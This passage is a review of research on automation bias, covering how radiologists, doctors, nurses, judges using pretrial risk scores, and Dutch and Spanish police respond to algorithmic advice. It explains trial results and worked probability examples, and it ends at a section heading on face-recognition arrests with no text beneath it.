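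By that standard the AI was more accurate than 78 percent of the radiologists. When radiologists saw its predictions, the average distance between their estimates and the AI's shrank by 18 percent, but their accuracy did not improve. Clinical history, which the AI lacked, reduced their average error by 4 percent. Properly combining the radiologists' information with the AI's predictions would therefore have produced more accurate estimates than either alone.

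Distrust does not explain this well. The radiologists saw 50 examples of the AI's output and read about its performance before they started. In a survey at the end, only 16 percent considered it inaccurate. Lack of effort is also unlikely to explain it, because a bonus for accuracy made no significant difference.

The average effect combines gains in some cases with losses in others. AI predictions helped when they indicated with high confidence that an abnormality was absent, and did harm when they were uncertain. They also helped radiologists who were unsure, but worsened the judgments of those who would otherwise have confidently ruled the abnormality out.

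Agarwal and colleagues explain the pattern with a model of how people update their beliefs. It uses odds, so that a probability of 40 percent becomes 2 to 3, and takes their logarithm so that pieces of evidence add up:

log-odds after advice = b × (evidence from the AI) + d × (log-odds before advice)

A perfect reasoner would give the AI and her own reading a weight of 1 each (b = d = 1), and would count as evidence only what the AI adds to what she already knows. The radiologists' estimated weights were 0.26 for the AI and 0.88 for their own reading. They gave the AI much too little weight, which the researchers call "automation neglect".

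The harm arose because the radiologists treated the AI's prediction as independent evidence, although it was based on the same X-ray they were reading. Neglect alone can't explain the harm, because a radiologist who gives her own reading full weight and moves only part of the way towards the right answer is still better off than if she had not moved.

Suppose, with invented figures, that 10 percent of patients have a certain abnormality. A radiologist sees a faint shadow on the X-ray and puts the probability at 40 percent, while the AI puts it at 25 percent. She has reason to lower her estimate, because the AI usually gives about 40 percent to images with a shadow like this one. The AI's prediction looks like a warning when compared with the 10 percent rate among all patients, but that comparison ignores the shadow, which she has already taken into account.

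If she overlooks this and treats the AI's prediction as independent evidence, it triples her odds from 2:3 to 2:1, and she arrives at 67 percent. If she also gives the prediction a weight of only 0.26, she arrives at about 47 percent. That is still above the 40 percent she started with, so the advice has moved her in the wrong direction even though she gave it less than full weight. In the experiment, radiologists tended to raise their estimates when the AI gave a probability between 20 and 60 percent, whereas a perfect reasoner would on average have lowered them.

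This is how one group can both under-weight good advice and be misled by it. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) reaches a similar theoretical conclusion, that extra information can worsen the decisions of people who ignore its overlap with what they already know, though it never worsens those of a perfect reasoner. The simple rule of weighting advice by each party's accuracy does not apply here either, because it assumes that the parties' errors are unrelated.

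The researchers inferred the model from the probabilities radiologists reported, without observing their reasoning directly, though it fitted the data much better than the alternatives they tested. The model also describes an average, and about 48 percent of the radiologists improved with AI. The five specialists may sometimes have been wrong, but the results held up under several other definitions of the correct answer.

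Agarwal and colleagues conclude that, unless training can correct these mistakes, most cases should go either to the AI alone or to a radiologist who does not see its prediction. That is a strong conclusion to draw from one experiment with one AI model, but it challenges the common assumption that a person must do at least as well with advice as without it. Telling radiologists to trust the AI more would not solve the problem, because a radiologist who gives more weight to a misread prediction moves further in the wrong direction.

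### Doctors with language models

A language model can explain a diagnosis and answer questions about it, which might help doctors judge its advice, but the evidence so far is not encouraging. Sánchez describes a trial by Goh and colleagues in which 50 doctors, half of them with access to GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, worked through complex written cases. The median score was 76 percent with the model and 74 percent without it, while GPT-4 alone scored 92 percent.

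Newer models are much more capable, but GPT-4 already performed well above the doctors who used it, so its ability did not limit their performance. They may have asked it the wrong questions, stuck to their first impressions or dismissed correct suggestions. The trial did not test these explanations, and only dismissing correct suggestions would clearly count as under-reliance. The confidence interval ran from 4 points worse to 8 points better, so using GPT-4 may also have had a modest benefit.

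A more recent randomised trial tested how doctors perform when the model is wrong. All 44 doctors had completed a 20-hour course in AI literacy. One group received the model's ordinary suggestions for six cases. The other received suggestions for the same cases, but with deliberate, clinically significant errors in three of them. According to Sánchez, the doctors who received the errors reasoned less accurately.

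The doctors in this trial could choose whether to consult the model. One proposed remedy for overreliance is to give advice only on request, but that was not enough to prevent it here. The doctors' training did not fully prevent it either, though it may have helped; the trial had no untrained doctors for comparison. Both groups had access to a model, so the trial can't show whether doctors with a partly wrong model do worse than doctors with none.

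Studies of this kind also differ in what they count as bias. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a 2026 simulation with residents in breast imaging, counted a response as automation bias whenever it matched the AI's incorrect suggestion. That definition includes residents who would have made the same mistake without the AI. Goddard's stricter measure avoids this by recording an answer before the advice appears, but doctors who have already committed to an answer may be more reluctant to change it.

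### Nurses and early warnings

Joint Activity Testing is a method for measuring how people perform with an AI system when its advice is good, mediocre or poor. In AI Frontiers, the method's developers describe a study in which about 450 nursing students and a dozen licensed nurses reviewed ten past intensive-care cases and rated their concern about each patient from 1 to 10. They did this without AI, with a predicted percentage risk of an emergency, with AI annotations highlighting relevant data, or with both.

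Participants did 53 to 67 percent better than without AI when the predictions were most accurate, and 96 to 120 percent worse when they were most misleading. The percentages refer to how well participants separated emergencies from other cases, so a result can be more than 100 percent worse. Suppose that nurses without AI rate their concern four points higher for emergencies than for other patients. If they do 100 percent worse, they rate both groups the same, and at 120 percent worse they are slightly more concerned about the patients who are not in danger.

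The losses were larger than the gains partly because the AI struggled with cases that nurses found easy. Its misleading predictions cancelled out the nurses' strengths, although in theory each could have covered for the other's weaknesses. Adding annotations to the predictions, which might have helped participants check them, did not significantly change the results.

The developers found that participants did not reliably tell right predictions from wrong ones, but they don't attribute this to laziness or a deliberate choice to leave the decision to the AI. Clinicians may also not realise afterwards that the AI misled them. *Automation complacency* (Saadeh, Janhonen and colleagues, 2025) describes a randomised study in which AI improved clinicians' overall accuracy but misled them in nearly half of the errors they still made. In interviews, all the clinicians denied that this had happened.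 Their denials, like the pilots' false memories of warning signs, suggest that hospitals can't measure overreliance by asking staff about it.

The figures of 53 to 67 percent and 96 to 120 percent are for the AI's best and worst predictions, not for a typical shift. Whether the AI would help overall depends on how often each kind occurs on a real ward. The developers of the testing method also have an interest in showing that it is needed. The study included only a dozen licensed nurses, so it offers little evidence on whether experience would have helped.

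### Does expertise protect clinicians?

The aviation experiments could not show whether experts were less prone to error than novices. Several medical studies tested both groups on the same task, and the experts did better. In the mammography experiment, when the suggestion was wrong, very experienced radiologists were right more than twice as often as inexperienced ones.

*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* provides a cleaner test, because its nine readers assessed scans both with and without AI markings. The AI had wrongly marked some scans as showing an aneurysm, a dangerous bulge in a blood vessel of the brain. Inexperienced readers rated 63 percent of these scans as unremarkable without the AI but only 23 percent with it. For moderately experienced readers, the figure fell from 60 to 47 percent. For very experienced readers,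 it was 63 percent both with and without the AI. Each group contributed only 30 readings per condition, so the AI may still have some effect on very experienced readers.

It therefore looks too strong to say that experts are as complacent as novices, a claim Zerilli and his co-authors took from human-factors research, when it comes to automation bias in radiology. But experts are still susceptible, since even the most experienced mammogram readers misjudged more than half of the cases in which they were given a wrong suggestion.

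Expertise also seems to make people resist advice in general. Goddard's more experienced doctors changed their answers less often (a correlation of −0.61 with years of experience), but they were no more accurate after seeing the advice than their less experienced colleagues. In a later analysis of the chest X-ray data, neither experience nor unaided accuracy reliably predicted which radiologists would benefit from AI. Agarwal and colleagues cite other work in which radiologists who judged their own accuracy more realistically gained more, so recognizing when they are likely to be wrong may matter more than their overall accuracy.

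### Does workload matter as much as in the cockpit?

In the original experiments, participants became complacent only when they had other tasks to do. The clinicians in these medical studies mostly worked on one case at a time, but wrong advice still misled many of them. This fits Lyell and Coiera's finding that automation bias also occurs when people have a single task.

It is less clear whether a heavy workload makes automation bias worse. Lyell and colleagues interrupted students with a dose calculation in some scenarios, and in others gave them eight medicines to prescribe instead of three. Neither change affected automation bias. But the longer lists barely made the task harder, since students working without alerts missed 48 percent of dangerous medicines on the long lists and 46 percent on the short ones. The interruptions were also mild, because half-finished orders stayed on the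 screen and students could see where they had stopped. Goddard's doctors reversed correct decisions about as often in cases of medium difficulty as in hard ones, but 27 reversals are too few to reveal a small difference.

None of these experiments resembled a night shift with a dozen patients and constant alarms. The cockpit experiments may still be the better guide to that kind of work, because their participants had to divide their attention.

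### Missed warnings and false alarms

In Skitka's flight task, students with an automated aid missed 41 percent of the events it failed to announce and followed 65 percent of its wrong instructions. The medical students missed 78 percent of dangerous medicines when the alert failed to appear, and followed 64 percent of false alarms. Commission errors (following wrong advice) were therefore more common than omission errors (missing what the aid failed to flag) in the flight task, but less common in prescribing.

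The difference comes from how hard the tasks were without help. Unaided students missed 3 percent of the same events in the flight task, while unaided medical students missed 49 percent of the dangerous medicines. When the automation failed to warn of a problem, the error rate therefore rose by about 38 percentage points in the flight task and 29 in prescribing. False alarms raised the error rate by 57 points in prescribing, where students rarely withheld a safe medicine without one. In both settings, wrong advice changed more decisions than missing advice.

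That does not make silent failures less dangerous. A doctor who wrongly withholds a safe medicine may hear about it from the patient or a pharmacist, but nothing draws attention to a warning that never appeared. Most of the dangerous prescriptions in the experiment could also have caused serious harm.

Specialists can also be misled when an AI fails to flag something. In an eye-tracking study that Sánchez describes, ten readers from the British breast-screening programme examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. On cancers that the AI had missed, their median detection rate fell from 71 percent without AI to 39 percent with it. The researchers had deliberately included unusually many AI errors, so the drop does not show how many cancers such readers would miss in ordinary screening, but it fits the usual explanation of complacency. According to *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader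 performance on mammography*, a report from the radiology news site AuntMinnie, the readers were less likely to look at the cancers the AI had left unmarked, and spent less time on them when they did.

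## Do judges defer to risk scores?

In the medical experiments, wrong advice led doctors and radiologists to give many wrong answers where they would otherwise have been right. Some American courts have used risk scores for more than 20 years. In two randomised trials, seeing the scores changed judges' decisions, but less often than the medical results might suggest.

### How a score reaches the judge

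Dozens of American jurisdictions use the Public Safety Assessment (PSA). It turns a defendant's age and eight facts about his criminal history into two ratings from 1 to 6, one for the risk of missing court and one for the risk of a new offence, plus a warning flag for violence. Local rules convert these into a recommendation on bail and supervision. The developers appear to have estimated the weight of each factor with logistic regression, a long-established statistical method, and rounded the weights so staff could add them easily. Most risk assessment tools now in use seem to rest on similar older statistics, according to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, although people often call them AI.

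In Dane County, Wisconsin, court staff looked up each defendant's record and gave the official at the first hearing a printout of the scores. The official also had a police officer's sworn account of the arrest and heard from the prosecutor and the defence lawyer, who had the printout too. Four counties in Utah hold no hearing at this stage. The judge reads the charges, the officer's account and the PSA in an online system and decides from those.

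At sentencing, the advice is about someone a court has already convicted. In 2003, Virginia introduced a tool to identify low-risk offenders whom judges could divert from prison. Judges may ignore the recommendation in all three places.

### Predictions in the laboratory

In laboratory studies, researchers have given similar advice to people with no legal training. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that Grgić-Hlača and colleagues (2019) found participants changed their predictions in only 7 percent of cases after seeing an algorithm's advice. In an experiment by Green and Chen (2019), participants who received advice predicted reoffending more accurately than a control group, but significantly less accurately than the algorithm alone. The advice reduced false positives for both black and white defendants, but its effect on predictions for high-risk defendants differed by race.

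The 7 percent figure may understate the influence of the advice, because participants had no reason to change predictions that already matched it. If the algorithm disagreed with participants in 30 percent of cases, changing 7 percent of all predictions would mean they changed their prediction in nearly a quarter of the disagreements.

These participants also had a simpler task than judges do. They saw a short list of relevant facts, whereas judges have to read police reports, victims' statements and clinical assessments. A judge might rely on a score to simplify all that material, or might overlook the score among it. The participants only had to predict what a defendant would do, and their predictions did not send anyone to jail.

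*AI, Meet Human* (Punzi, Pellungrini and colleagues, 2024), a survey of systems that combine human and machine decisions, makes a much stronger claim. It describes a pilot study in which legal experts with a faulty machine assistant adopted recommendations based on irrelevant or random factors. In extreme cases, the experts knowingly introduced random factors themselves. The survey treats this as a sign of "almost blind trust" in machines, but gives no sample size for the pilot.

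The reference is to a 2006 paper by Englich, Mussweiler and Strack, *Playing Dice with Criminal Sentences*. Its subtitle mentions "irrelevant anchors", which are arbitrary numbers that pull later estimates towards them. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi list it among experiments on anchoring in judges and jurors when they discuss how people decide without software. The survey therefore seems to have misdescribed the paper, which should not count as evidence that legal experts trust machines blindly.

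Risk scores could still influence judges through anchoring, because if an arbitrary number can shift a sentence, a score might too, even when the judge has a low opinion of it. But a rating from 1 to 6 is not a number of months in prison, so it is unclear how much it would shift the sentence.

### The Wisconsin trial

*Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) describes the design of the first randomised field trial of a risk score in court, which ran in Dane County from mid-2017 to the end of 2019. A clerk numbered cases in the order they arrived, and staff made the PSA printout available at the first hearing only if the case number was even. Court commissioners made the decisions, although the research papers call them judges.

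The early analyses cover 1,891 defendants, about 40 percent of the cases in the trial. Commissioners could demand cash bail or accept a signature bond, which is a written promise to return to court. They accepted signature bonds from 705 of the 948 defendants whose PSA scores they saw and 705 of the 943 whose scores they did not see, so the rate was almost the same in both groups.

Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, tested whether the PSA helped commissioners choose the right people. Because of selective labels, nobody can observe what a defendant on cash bail would have done on a signature bond. Randomisation offers a way round this. Call a defendant "safe" if he would not be rearrested on a signature bond. Then

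share given unnecessary bail = share who are safe − share who are safe and got a signature bond.

We don't know the first term on the right, but random assignment makes it equal in the two groups, apart from chance, so it cancels out when we subtract one group from the other. We can get the second term from court records. In the early data, 52.4 percent of defendants without a score and 53.1 percent of those with one got a signature bond and were not rearrested. The PSA therefore reduced unnecessary bail by an estimated 0.7 percentage points, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

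In more refined estimates, Ben-Michael and colleagues found no significant change in the commissioners' accuracy for missed court dates, new offences or new violent offences. This well-known null result from the trial concerns whether decisions improved, and leaves open whether the PSA influenced them.

### Why agreement is not reliance

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi write that judges who received the PSA followed its recommendations 70 percent of the time. The trial's table gives 75.5 percent for that group. When the commissioners had not seen the recommendation, their decisions matched it in 69.9 percent of cases.

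Judges who never saw the recommendation could still make decisions that matched it, because their decisions and the scores both depended partly on the defendant's criminal record. Showing judges the PSA produced the 5.6-point rise, which had a standard error of 2.0.

A judge can therefore agree with a risk score often while relying on it very little. Suppose one judge agrees with the score in 90 percent of cases and would have agreed in 89 percent without seeing it. Another agrees in 60 percent of cases but would have agreed in only 40 percent without seeing it. The second judge overrides the score four times as often, yet it has changed at least 20 percent of her decisions, while it may have changed as few as 1 percent of the first judge's.

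These are minimums because some decisions may move away from the recommendation and cancel out others that move towards it. Effects can also cancel out between types of case, as they did in Dane County. Commissioners who saw the PSA demanded cash bail more often when it recommended bail, and accepted a signature bond more often when it recommended one. These two shifts offset each other, so the total number of signature bonds stayed the same, though each shift is uncertain on its own.

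The same research group ran a second trial in Utah, again showing the PSA at random. *Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026) analyses 9,855 first arrests from that trial. The table compares the two trials, using percentages calculated from the published counts and shares.

| | Wisconsin, PSA hidden | Wisconsin, PSA shown | Utah, PSA hidden | Utah, PSA shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision matched the recommendation | 70% | 76% | 42% | 48% |
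| No cash bail, when the PSA recommended none | 85% | 89% | 20% | 28% |
| No cash bail, when the PSA recommended a stricter decision | 57% | 48% | 15% | 16% |

Agreement rose by about six percentage points in both places, although Utah's judges started out disagreeing with the PSA more than half the time. In Wisconsin, the rise equals nearly a fifth of the decisions that would otherwise have gone against the recommendation, and in Utah about a tenth. The similarity between these rises and the 7 percent of predictions that changed in the laboratory may be a coincidence, since the court figures are net changes in decisions about real people.

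The PSA had the most effect where it contradicted local habit. In Dane County, where commissioners were usually lenient, it changed decisions more when it recommended bail. Utah's judges were usually strict, and almost all of the shift in their decisions came when it recommended release. Part of the reason is that commissioners who already accept 85 percent of signature bonds cannot accept many more.

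Utah's judges had no hearing, so they lacked the private information that a commissioner gathers from watching a defendant and listening to the lawyers. Agreement still rose by a similar amount in both courts, which gives no sign that the judges relied more heavily on the score to make up for this. But the two courts differ in too many ways for a clean comparison.

Both trials may understate the PSA's influence. The same officials decided cases with and without it, so they could have learned how it weighs a record and applied that method to defendants whose scores they did not see. A trial's result may also depend on which officials decide the cases. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025) uses simulated judges and the Dane County data to explore how a trial's estimate would change with how strongly judges respond to a score.

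### Changed decisions, unchanged outcomes

The trial's final report, *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Danser, Greiner and colleagues, 2024), qualifies the early results. It found modest but statistically significant shifts in decisions towards the recommendations. Among defendants rated 5 out of 6 for the risk of a new offence, 45 percent got a signature bond when the commissioner saw the PSA and 58 percent when the commissioner did not. Bail of $500 or less accounted for most of the difference.

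Those shifts produced no measurable benefit. New offences occurred in 28 percent of cases with the PSA and 27 percent without it. Missed court dates, violent offences, days in jail and measures of racial fairness did not change significantly either.

Danser and colleagues offer two tentative explanations. The PSA did not separate risky defendants from safe ones very well in Dane County, where people with high scores for missing court missed it only modestly more often than people with low scores. Bail also seems to have deterred few people. By their estimate, only about 5 percent of defendants would misbehave on a signature bond but not on low cash bail. Even a perfect score could not have improved outcomes much if the bail decision had so little effect on them.

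In their analysis of the Utah trial, Imai and colleagues distinguish four groups of defendants: those whom bail would keep from offending, those who would offend with or without it, those who would offend in neither case, and those whom bail would push into a new offence. A conventional risk score groups together everyone likely to offend if released, whether or not bail would stop them. Judges who saw the PSA imposed less bail, so in this analysis their decisions look better the more weight one gives to the harm of bail itself. Whether Utah's judges made better use of their discretion therefore depends partly on values.

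Before-and-after comparisons often suggest larger effects, but they are less trustworthy. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite a 2019 review of 22 observational studies in which the use of risk assessment instruments was associated with lower incarceration (odds ratio 0.63). They call the reduction small, but that ratio would lower a court's incarceration rate from 50 percent to 39 percent. More than half of the studies had a serious risk of bias, which is a better reason for caution than the size of the reduction.

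Arnold Ventures, the foundation that paid for the PSA's development, published an article reporting that release without bail had nearly doubled in Lucas County, Ohio, after the court adopted the PSA. The foundation later added a note saying that nobody could reproduce the research results behind the article, and that a new analysis had replaced them.

### Which recommendations judges override

Judges often override risk scores. Utah judges who had the Public Safety Assessment imposed bail or detention in 72 percent of the cases where it recommended release without bail, though that alone does not show algorithm aversion.

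Ben-Michael and colleagues estimate that following the PSA's recommendations in every Dane County case would have led to unnecessary bail substantially more often than the commissioners' decisions did. They also found no clear evidence that seeing the PSA helped commissioners judge when to depart from its recommendations.

Judges might be right to defer more to a better tool. Kleinberg and colleagues (2018) trained a machine-learning model on bail cases and simulated what would happen if courts followed it. They estimated that courts could cut crime by up to 24.7 percent, or jailing by up to 41.9 percent. The judges in their data released defendants with a 75 percent predicted risk almost as readily as those with a 48 percent risk. They apparently gave too much weight to the current charge, so they tended to release high-risk defendants who had been arrested for something minor.

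Angelova and colleagues (2025) used the random assignment of cases to 62 judges to study how well each judge overrides an algorithm's recommendations. Some judges outperformed the algorithm. As Dyevre and Shahvaroughi summarise the study, the better judges were less likely to release defendants whose cases involved aggravating circumstances or a violent charge against an adult. The weaker ones were more likely to jail people with an out-of-state address, a weak predictor of misconduct. Both groups used information that the algorithm did not, but the better judges seem to have chosen more useful facts. The evidence is only suggestive because the study covered so few judges.

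In Virginia, Stevenson and Doleac (2024) found that offenders' age, marital status, employment and race all predicted departures from the sentencing advice. Departures linked to the first three tended to be lenient, while black offenders tended to receive longer sentences than the advice implied. When they simulated judges always following the instrument's recommendations, sentences were shorter and fewer people went to prison, but reoffending rose slightly. The reoffending estimate assumes that people in prison would have reoffended at the same rate as released people with the same score, which may not be true.

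Virginia's risk assessment tool influenced judges less over time, whereas judges who were growing complacent would be expected to rely on it more. They may have learned the tool's weaknesses or lost interest once it was no longer new.

A score also competes with human advice. Ebbesen and Konecni (1975) found that judges setting bail claimed to weigh many factors but appeared to rely almost entirely on the prosecutor's recommendation. The legal professionals in Kennedy's study likewise gave more weight to prosecutors than to algorithms when recommending sentences. In Dane County, the lawyers also saw the PSA, so it could have influenced the commissioner through their arguments. The trial's estimate includes any such influence and cannot separate it from the effect of the printout.

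### Political cover

Averages can hide a strong effect of risk scores on close cases. The Associated Press (2019) described a Dane County hearing for a man who had missed a court date and had three pending misdemeanour cases, one over an assault on his fiancée. The commissioner, Brian Asmus, called it "a close call", said he would "go along with the Public Safety Assessment" and accepted a signature bond.

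Albright studied such marginal cases in Kentucky. Ozer, Waggoner and Kennedy (2024), in *The Paradox of Algorithms and Blame on Public Decision-makers*, report her finding that a lenient recommendation made a lenient bail decision about 50 percent more likely. That is a relative increase, so it could mean a rise from 20 to 30 percent or from 40 to 60 percent. Utah's results look similar in relative terms, since the rise from 20 to 28 percent in the table is an increase of about 40 percent.

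Albright's explanation is that judges expect to share the blame if a released defendant commits a crime, because they can point to the lenient recommendation they followed. Surden, quoted by Ozer and colleagues, describes the reverse case, in which a judge who releases someone despite a high score must explain why she ignored a seemingly precise number in the record. In both cases, following the recommendation is safer for the judge.

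Concern about blame can lead a judge to follow a score even if it doesn't change her own estimate of the risk. Suppose, with invented numbers, that she sees a 2 percent chance that a defendant will commit a serious crime if released, whatever the score. If he did, she would receive 100 units of blame for a decision made without a score, 60 if the score had recommended release and 150 if it had recommended detention. Multiplying each by 2 percent gives an expected blame of 2, 1.2 or 3 units. If she values the defendant's freedom at 1.5 units, she will release him only when the score recommends it.

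The judge bases her decision on how she expects other people to react to it. Warnings about automation bias would not change that decision, because she has overlooked nothing. More information about the tool's accuracy might not change it either.

Aviation has no close equivalent. A pilot may be able to defend himself at an inquiry by showing that he obeyed a warning, but unlike a judge, he is in physical danger himself if the warning was false.

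Ozer and colleagues tested whether a score actually protects judges from blame. They asked 2,765 Americans to read about a judge who gave probation to a repeat drunk driver, who then killed a pedestrian, and to rate how much they blamed her. In some versions the judge had decided alone, and in others she had followed or rejected advice from an algorithm, a probation officer or both.

Following the algorithm did not reduce the blame a judge received. On a 100-point scale, respondents gave about 9 points more blame to the judge who agreed with the algorithm than to the judge who decided alone, and about 6 points more to the judge who rejected its advice. Both effects were small, and neither appeared in a second experiment. Respondents also blamed the algorithm, but they did not blame the judge less as a result. Some seem to have felt that a judge who followed it had given up her duty to use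 her own judgement.

These results weaken the claim that following a recommendation protects judges from public blame, but judges could still mistakenly believe that it does and act on that belief. They may also worry more about newspapers, colleagues or an election opponent than about the average survey respondent. Albright's result has other possible explanations. A judge may use the recommendation to decide a close case, or may conclude from it that the risk is lower than she thought. An experiment could help separate these explanations by varying whether the recommendation goes into the public record. If judges follow recommendations for political cover, one that only the judge sees should have less effect.

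### Is there evidence of over-reliance?

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that the available evidence does not suggest that judges over-rely on risk scores, and that this should calm fears of automation bias in court. They are right that judges do not follow the scores wholesale. Judges often override them, the trials found modest shifts in decisions, and the influence of Virginia's instrument declined.

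How often judges override recommendations does not show whether they over-rely on them. A judge could reject half of all recommendations and still follow the wrong ones. The medical experiments could test for over-reliance by planting errors, but nobody can do that in real bail hearings, and court records reveal only some of the errors that occur naturally.

Their account also omits two important sources, the final report of the Dane County trial and Albright's Kentucky study. The null result they cite comes from the early Dane County analyses. The final report shows that commissioners demanded bail more often from high-scoring defendants, with no reduction in crime. The commissioners gave weight to advice that seems to have been of little use, though this is not automation bias in the strict sense, because nothing in front of them showed that the recommendations were wrong. The harm was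 limited, since time in jail did not increase overall.

The tools are also weak. Zerilli and his co-authors would predict little complacency with scores this unreliable, so its absence is weak evidence of how judges would treat a score that was nearly always right. The only evidence here on how reliance changes over the years comes from Virginia, and both randomised trials tested the same American instrument. Career judges in a European court, who do not face elections, might respond differently.

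Language models could change the situation more than a better risk score would. Ben-Michael and colleagues gave Llama 3, an open model from 2024, the same facts the PSA uses and asked it to decide on bail as if it were a Dane County judge. Llama 3 would have imposed unnecessary bail substantially more often than the commissioners did. Far more capable models now exist. The test also had the model make the decision itself, so it does not show what judges would do with a model's advice.

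A language model can also read the police report and clinical notes that the PSA doesn't use, and it can give reasons for its recommendation. Judges now have good reason to override the PSA, a nine-item checklist, because they know things about the case that it leaves out. They would have less reason to override software that had read the whole file, and they might find it harder to tell when it was wrong.

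## What do police officers, forensic examiners and caseworkers do with automated advice?

A judge who sees a risk score usually has time to weigh it, and there are often lawyers who can dispute it. By contrast, a police officer may have to decide within moments which road to block, a fingerprint examiner compares images one after another, and a caseworker on a child-protection hotline decides whether a phone call justifies an investigation. Kennedy's experiments with legal professionals showed that how much people rely on automated advice also varies with the task.

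### Dutch officers and predicted escape routes

Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen (2023), in *‘Just like I thought’*, tested 124 Dutch police officers with a mock version of a system that the Dutch police were developing. In an online survey, officers read about a burglary, a cash-machine robbery and a stabbing. For each crime, the system recommended one of two places to intercept the suspects, and the officers then chose between the two.

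The researchers knew from interviews which place police officers would normally favour. After a cash-machine robbery, for example, officers expect the robbers to head for the highway in a fast car. The researchers randomly varied whether the advice matched the officers' usual judgement and whether it came with a short explanation.

Across 294 responses, officers' trust in the advice averaged about 5.3 out of 7 when it matched and 4.9 when it did not. The difference was statistically significant, but trust in the contrary advice was still above the midpoint of the scale, so on average officers did not distrust it. Explanations had no significant effect.

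Selten and colleagues conclude that officers "trust and follow" advice that confirms what they already thought. Their evidence that officers follow such advice is much weaker than their evidence that officers trust it, because they tested following only through its link with trust. Each extra point of trust raised the odds that an officer would follow the advice by a little over a quarter. On that estimate, the difference in trust between advice that confirms an officer's view and advice that contradicts it would raise a 60 percent chance of following the advice to only about 62 percent.

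The analysis also leaves out a group of officers who received no advice, so it can't show whether the others relied on the advice or merely agreed with it. The researchers suggest that automation bias is less of a risk in front-line work than in fields such as aviation, but the experiment can't establish that, because its scenarios had no correct answer and so none of the advice was wrong.

### Selective adherence

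Selective adherence means following advice when it fits one's prior view and discounting it otherwise. The term comes from Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc, who used it for advice that matches stereotypes. *Automation Bias and the Principles of Judicial Review* (Kazim and Tomlinson, 2023) describes Alon-Barkat and Busuioc's three Dutch experiments, which had 2,854 participants in total. Participants decided whether a school should renew teachers' contracts, using a written evaluation and a numerical prediction of each teacher's performance. Some believed that an algorithm had made the prediction, and others that a person had.

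Participants were no more likely to follow the algorithm than the person. But in the second experiment, they were more likely to act on a low prediction if the teacher had a Moroccan name rather than a Dutch one. This also happened with human predictions, so it was not specific to automation.

The third experiment, with civil servants, found no selective adherence, and they followed the algorithm's advice less than the human expert's. It took place shortly after a scandal in which the Dutch tax authorities had flagged benefit claims for scrutiny using an algorithm that took nationality into account. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc think the scandal had made officials more alert to discrimination and more wary of algorithms.

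Trusting advice more when it agrees with one's own view can be perfectly reasonable. Suppose that an officer and a program each pick the right one of two roads 70 percent of the time, and that their errors are unrelated. When they agree, the probability that they are right is

(0.7 × 0.7) / (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3) = 0.84.

When the officer and the program disagree, each has a 50 percent chance of being right. The officer should therefore have more confidence in advice that matches their own view, so the trust gap in the Dutch police experiment does not by itself show bias. But if the officer's view is a prejudice that is right only half the time, the program has a 70 percent chance of being right whether or not they agree, and the officer would be wrong to trust it more when it fits the prejudice.

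Selective adherence is easy to miss in averages. Suppose half the advice an officer receives fits her view. If she follows 90 percent of that half and 30 percent of the rest, she follows 60 percent overall, the same as a colleague who follows 60 percent of each kind. Telling the first officer to trust the software more might only make her follow more of the advice she already agrees with, and telling her to trust it less might make her reject more of the advice that could correct her.

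### Spanish police and VioGén

Police in most of Spain use a system called VioGén to estimate the risk that a woman who has suffered violence from a partner or former partner will suffer it again. They have made more than seven million assessments with it since 2007. An officer hears the woman's account, checks it against other sources where possible and fills in a form. The 2019 version has 35 indicators, such as threats with weapons or extreme jealousy. The software adds up the weighted answers and assigns a risk level, which determines what protection the police must provide. The officer may raise the level but not lower it.

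Spanish police officers kept the risk level that VioGén assigned in 95 percent of cases, according to a 2014 study cited in Eticas' *The External Audit of the VioGén System* (2022) and AlgorithmWatch's *Automating Society Report 2020*. Eticas, which audits algorithms, takes this to mean that officers see the level as more than a recommendation and hand their judgement over to the system. However, Spain has revised the assessment rules several times since the study.

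The figure would be hard to interpret even if it were current. An officer who thinks the level is too high can do nothing about it, so the disagreement counts as acceptance. Many of the other officers may have agreed with the level. As in court, agreement does not show how much the advice changed the decision.

The officer's judgement also enters the assessment before the software produces a risk level. Two policewomen interviewed for *Tres sistemas de policía predictiva en España* (Martínez Garay, 2025) said that practically every item on the form requires the officer's own assessment. For instance, whether jealousy is extreme depends partly on what the officer considers normal in a relationship. An officer who believes that a woman is in danger might answer such questions in a way that raises the risk level, without overriding the software.

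It is also unclear how often officers ought to raise the risk level. Martínez Garay summarises a study, by people involved in the system, that followed 7,147 new complaints for ten months. About 9 percent of the women rated at no appreciable risk or low risk reported further violence. The published accuracy figures imply that this 9 percent made up about 3 percent of the whole sample. If officers raised the level in 5 percent of cases and chose the right ones, they could in principle raise it for all of these women, but the 95 percent figure does not show which cases they chose.

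Officers may still defer too much to the software, especially when they are busy. Eticas cites a report that they relied more on the automated level as their workload grew during the pandemic. But raising the level creates more protection work, so an overworked unit has a reason not to raise it even if nobody in the unit trusts the software.

Public criticism has focused on women who were killed after the system had rated their risk as low. Madrid's regional government has called for a review because three of the last four women killed there had a low rating. Four deaths are too few to show whether the system works. In 2021, about 87 percent of active cases in Spain were at one of the two lowest levels. If most cases still have a low rating, three out of four is about what we would expect even if the ratings had no connection with who was killed.

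Better data could help. *An algorithm told police she was safe. Then her husband killed her* (The New York Times, 2024) reported that the government had not published comprehensive data on the system's effectiveness and had refused an outside audit of the algorithm. In January 2025 the government announced an overhaul, which *Spain overhauls domestic violence system after criticism* (The New York Times, 2025) linked to questions about whether the system worked.

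The new rules, in the Secretaría de Estado de Seguridad's *Instrucción 1/2025* (2025), took effect in June 2025. They abolish the "no appreciable risk" level, partly because some women with that rating were later seriously assaulted. They also state that the final decision belongs to the officer, who may disagree with the system, but officers can still only raise the risk level.

### Arrests after false face-recognition matches

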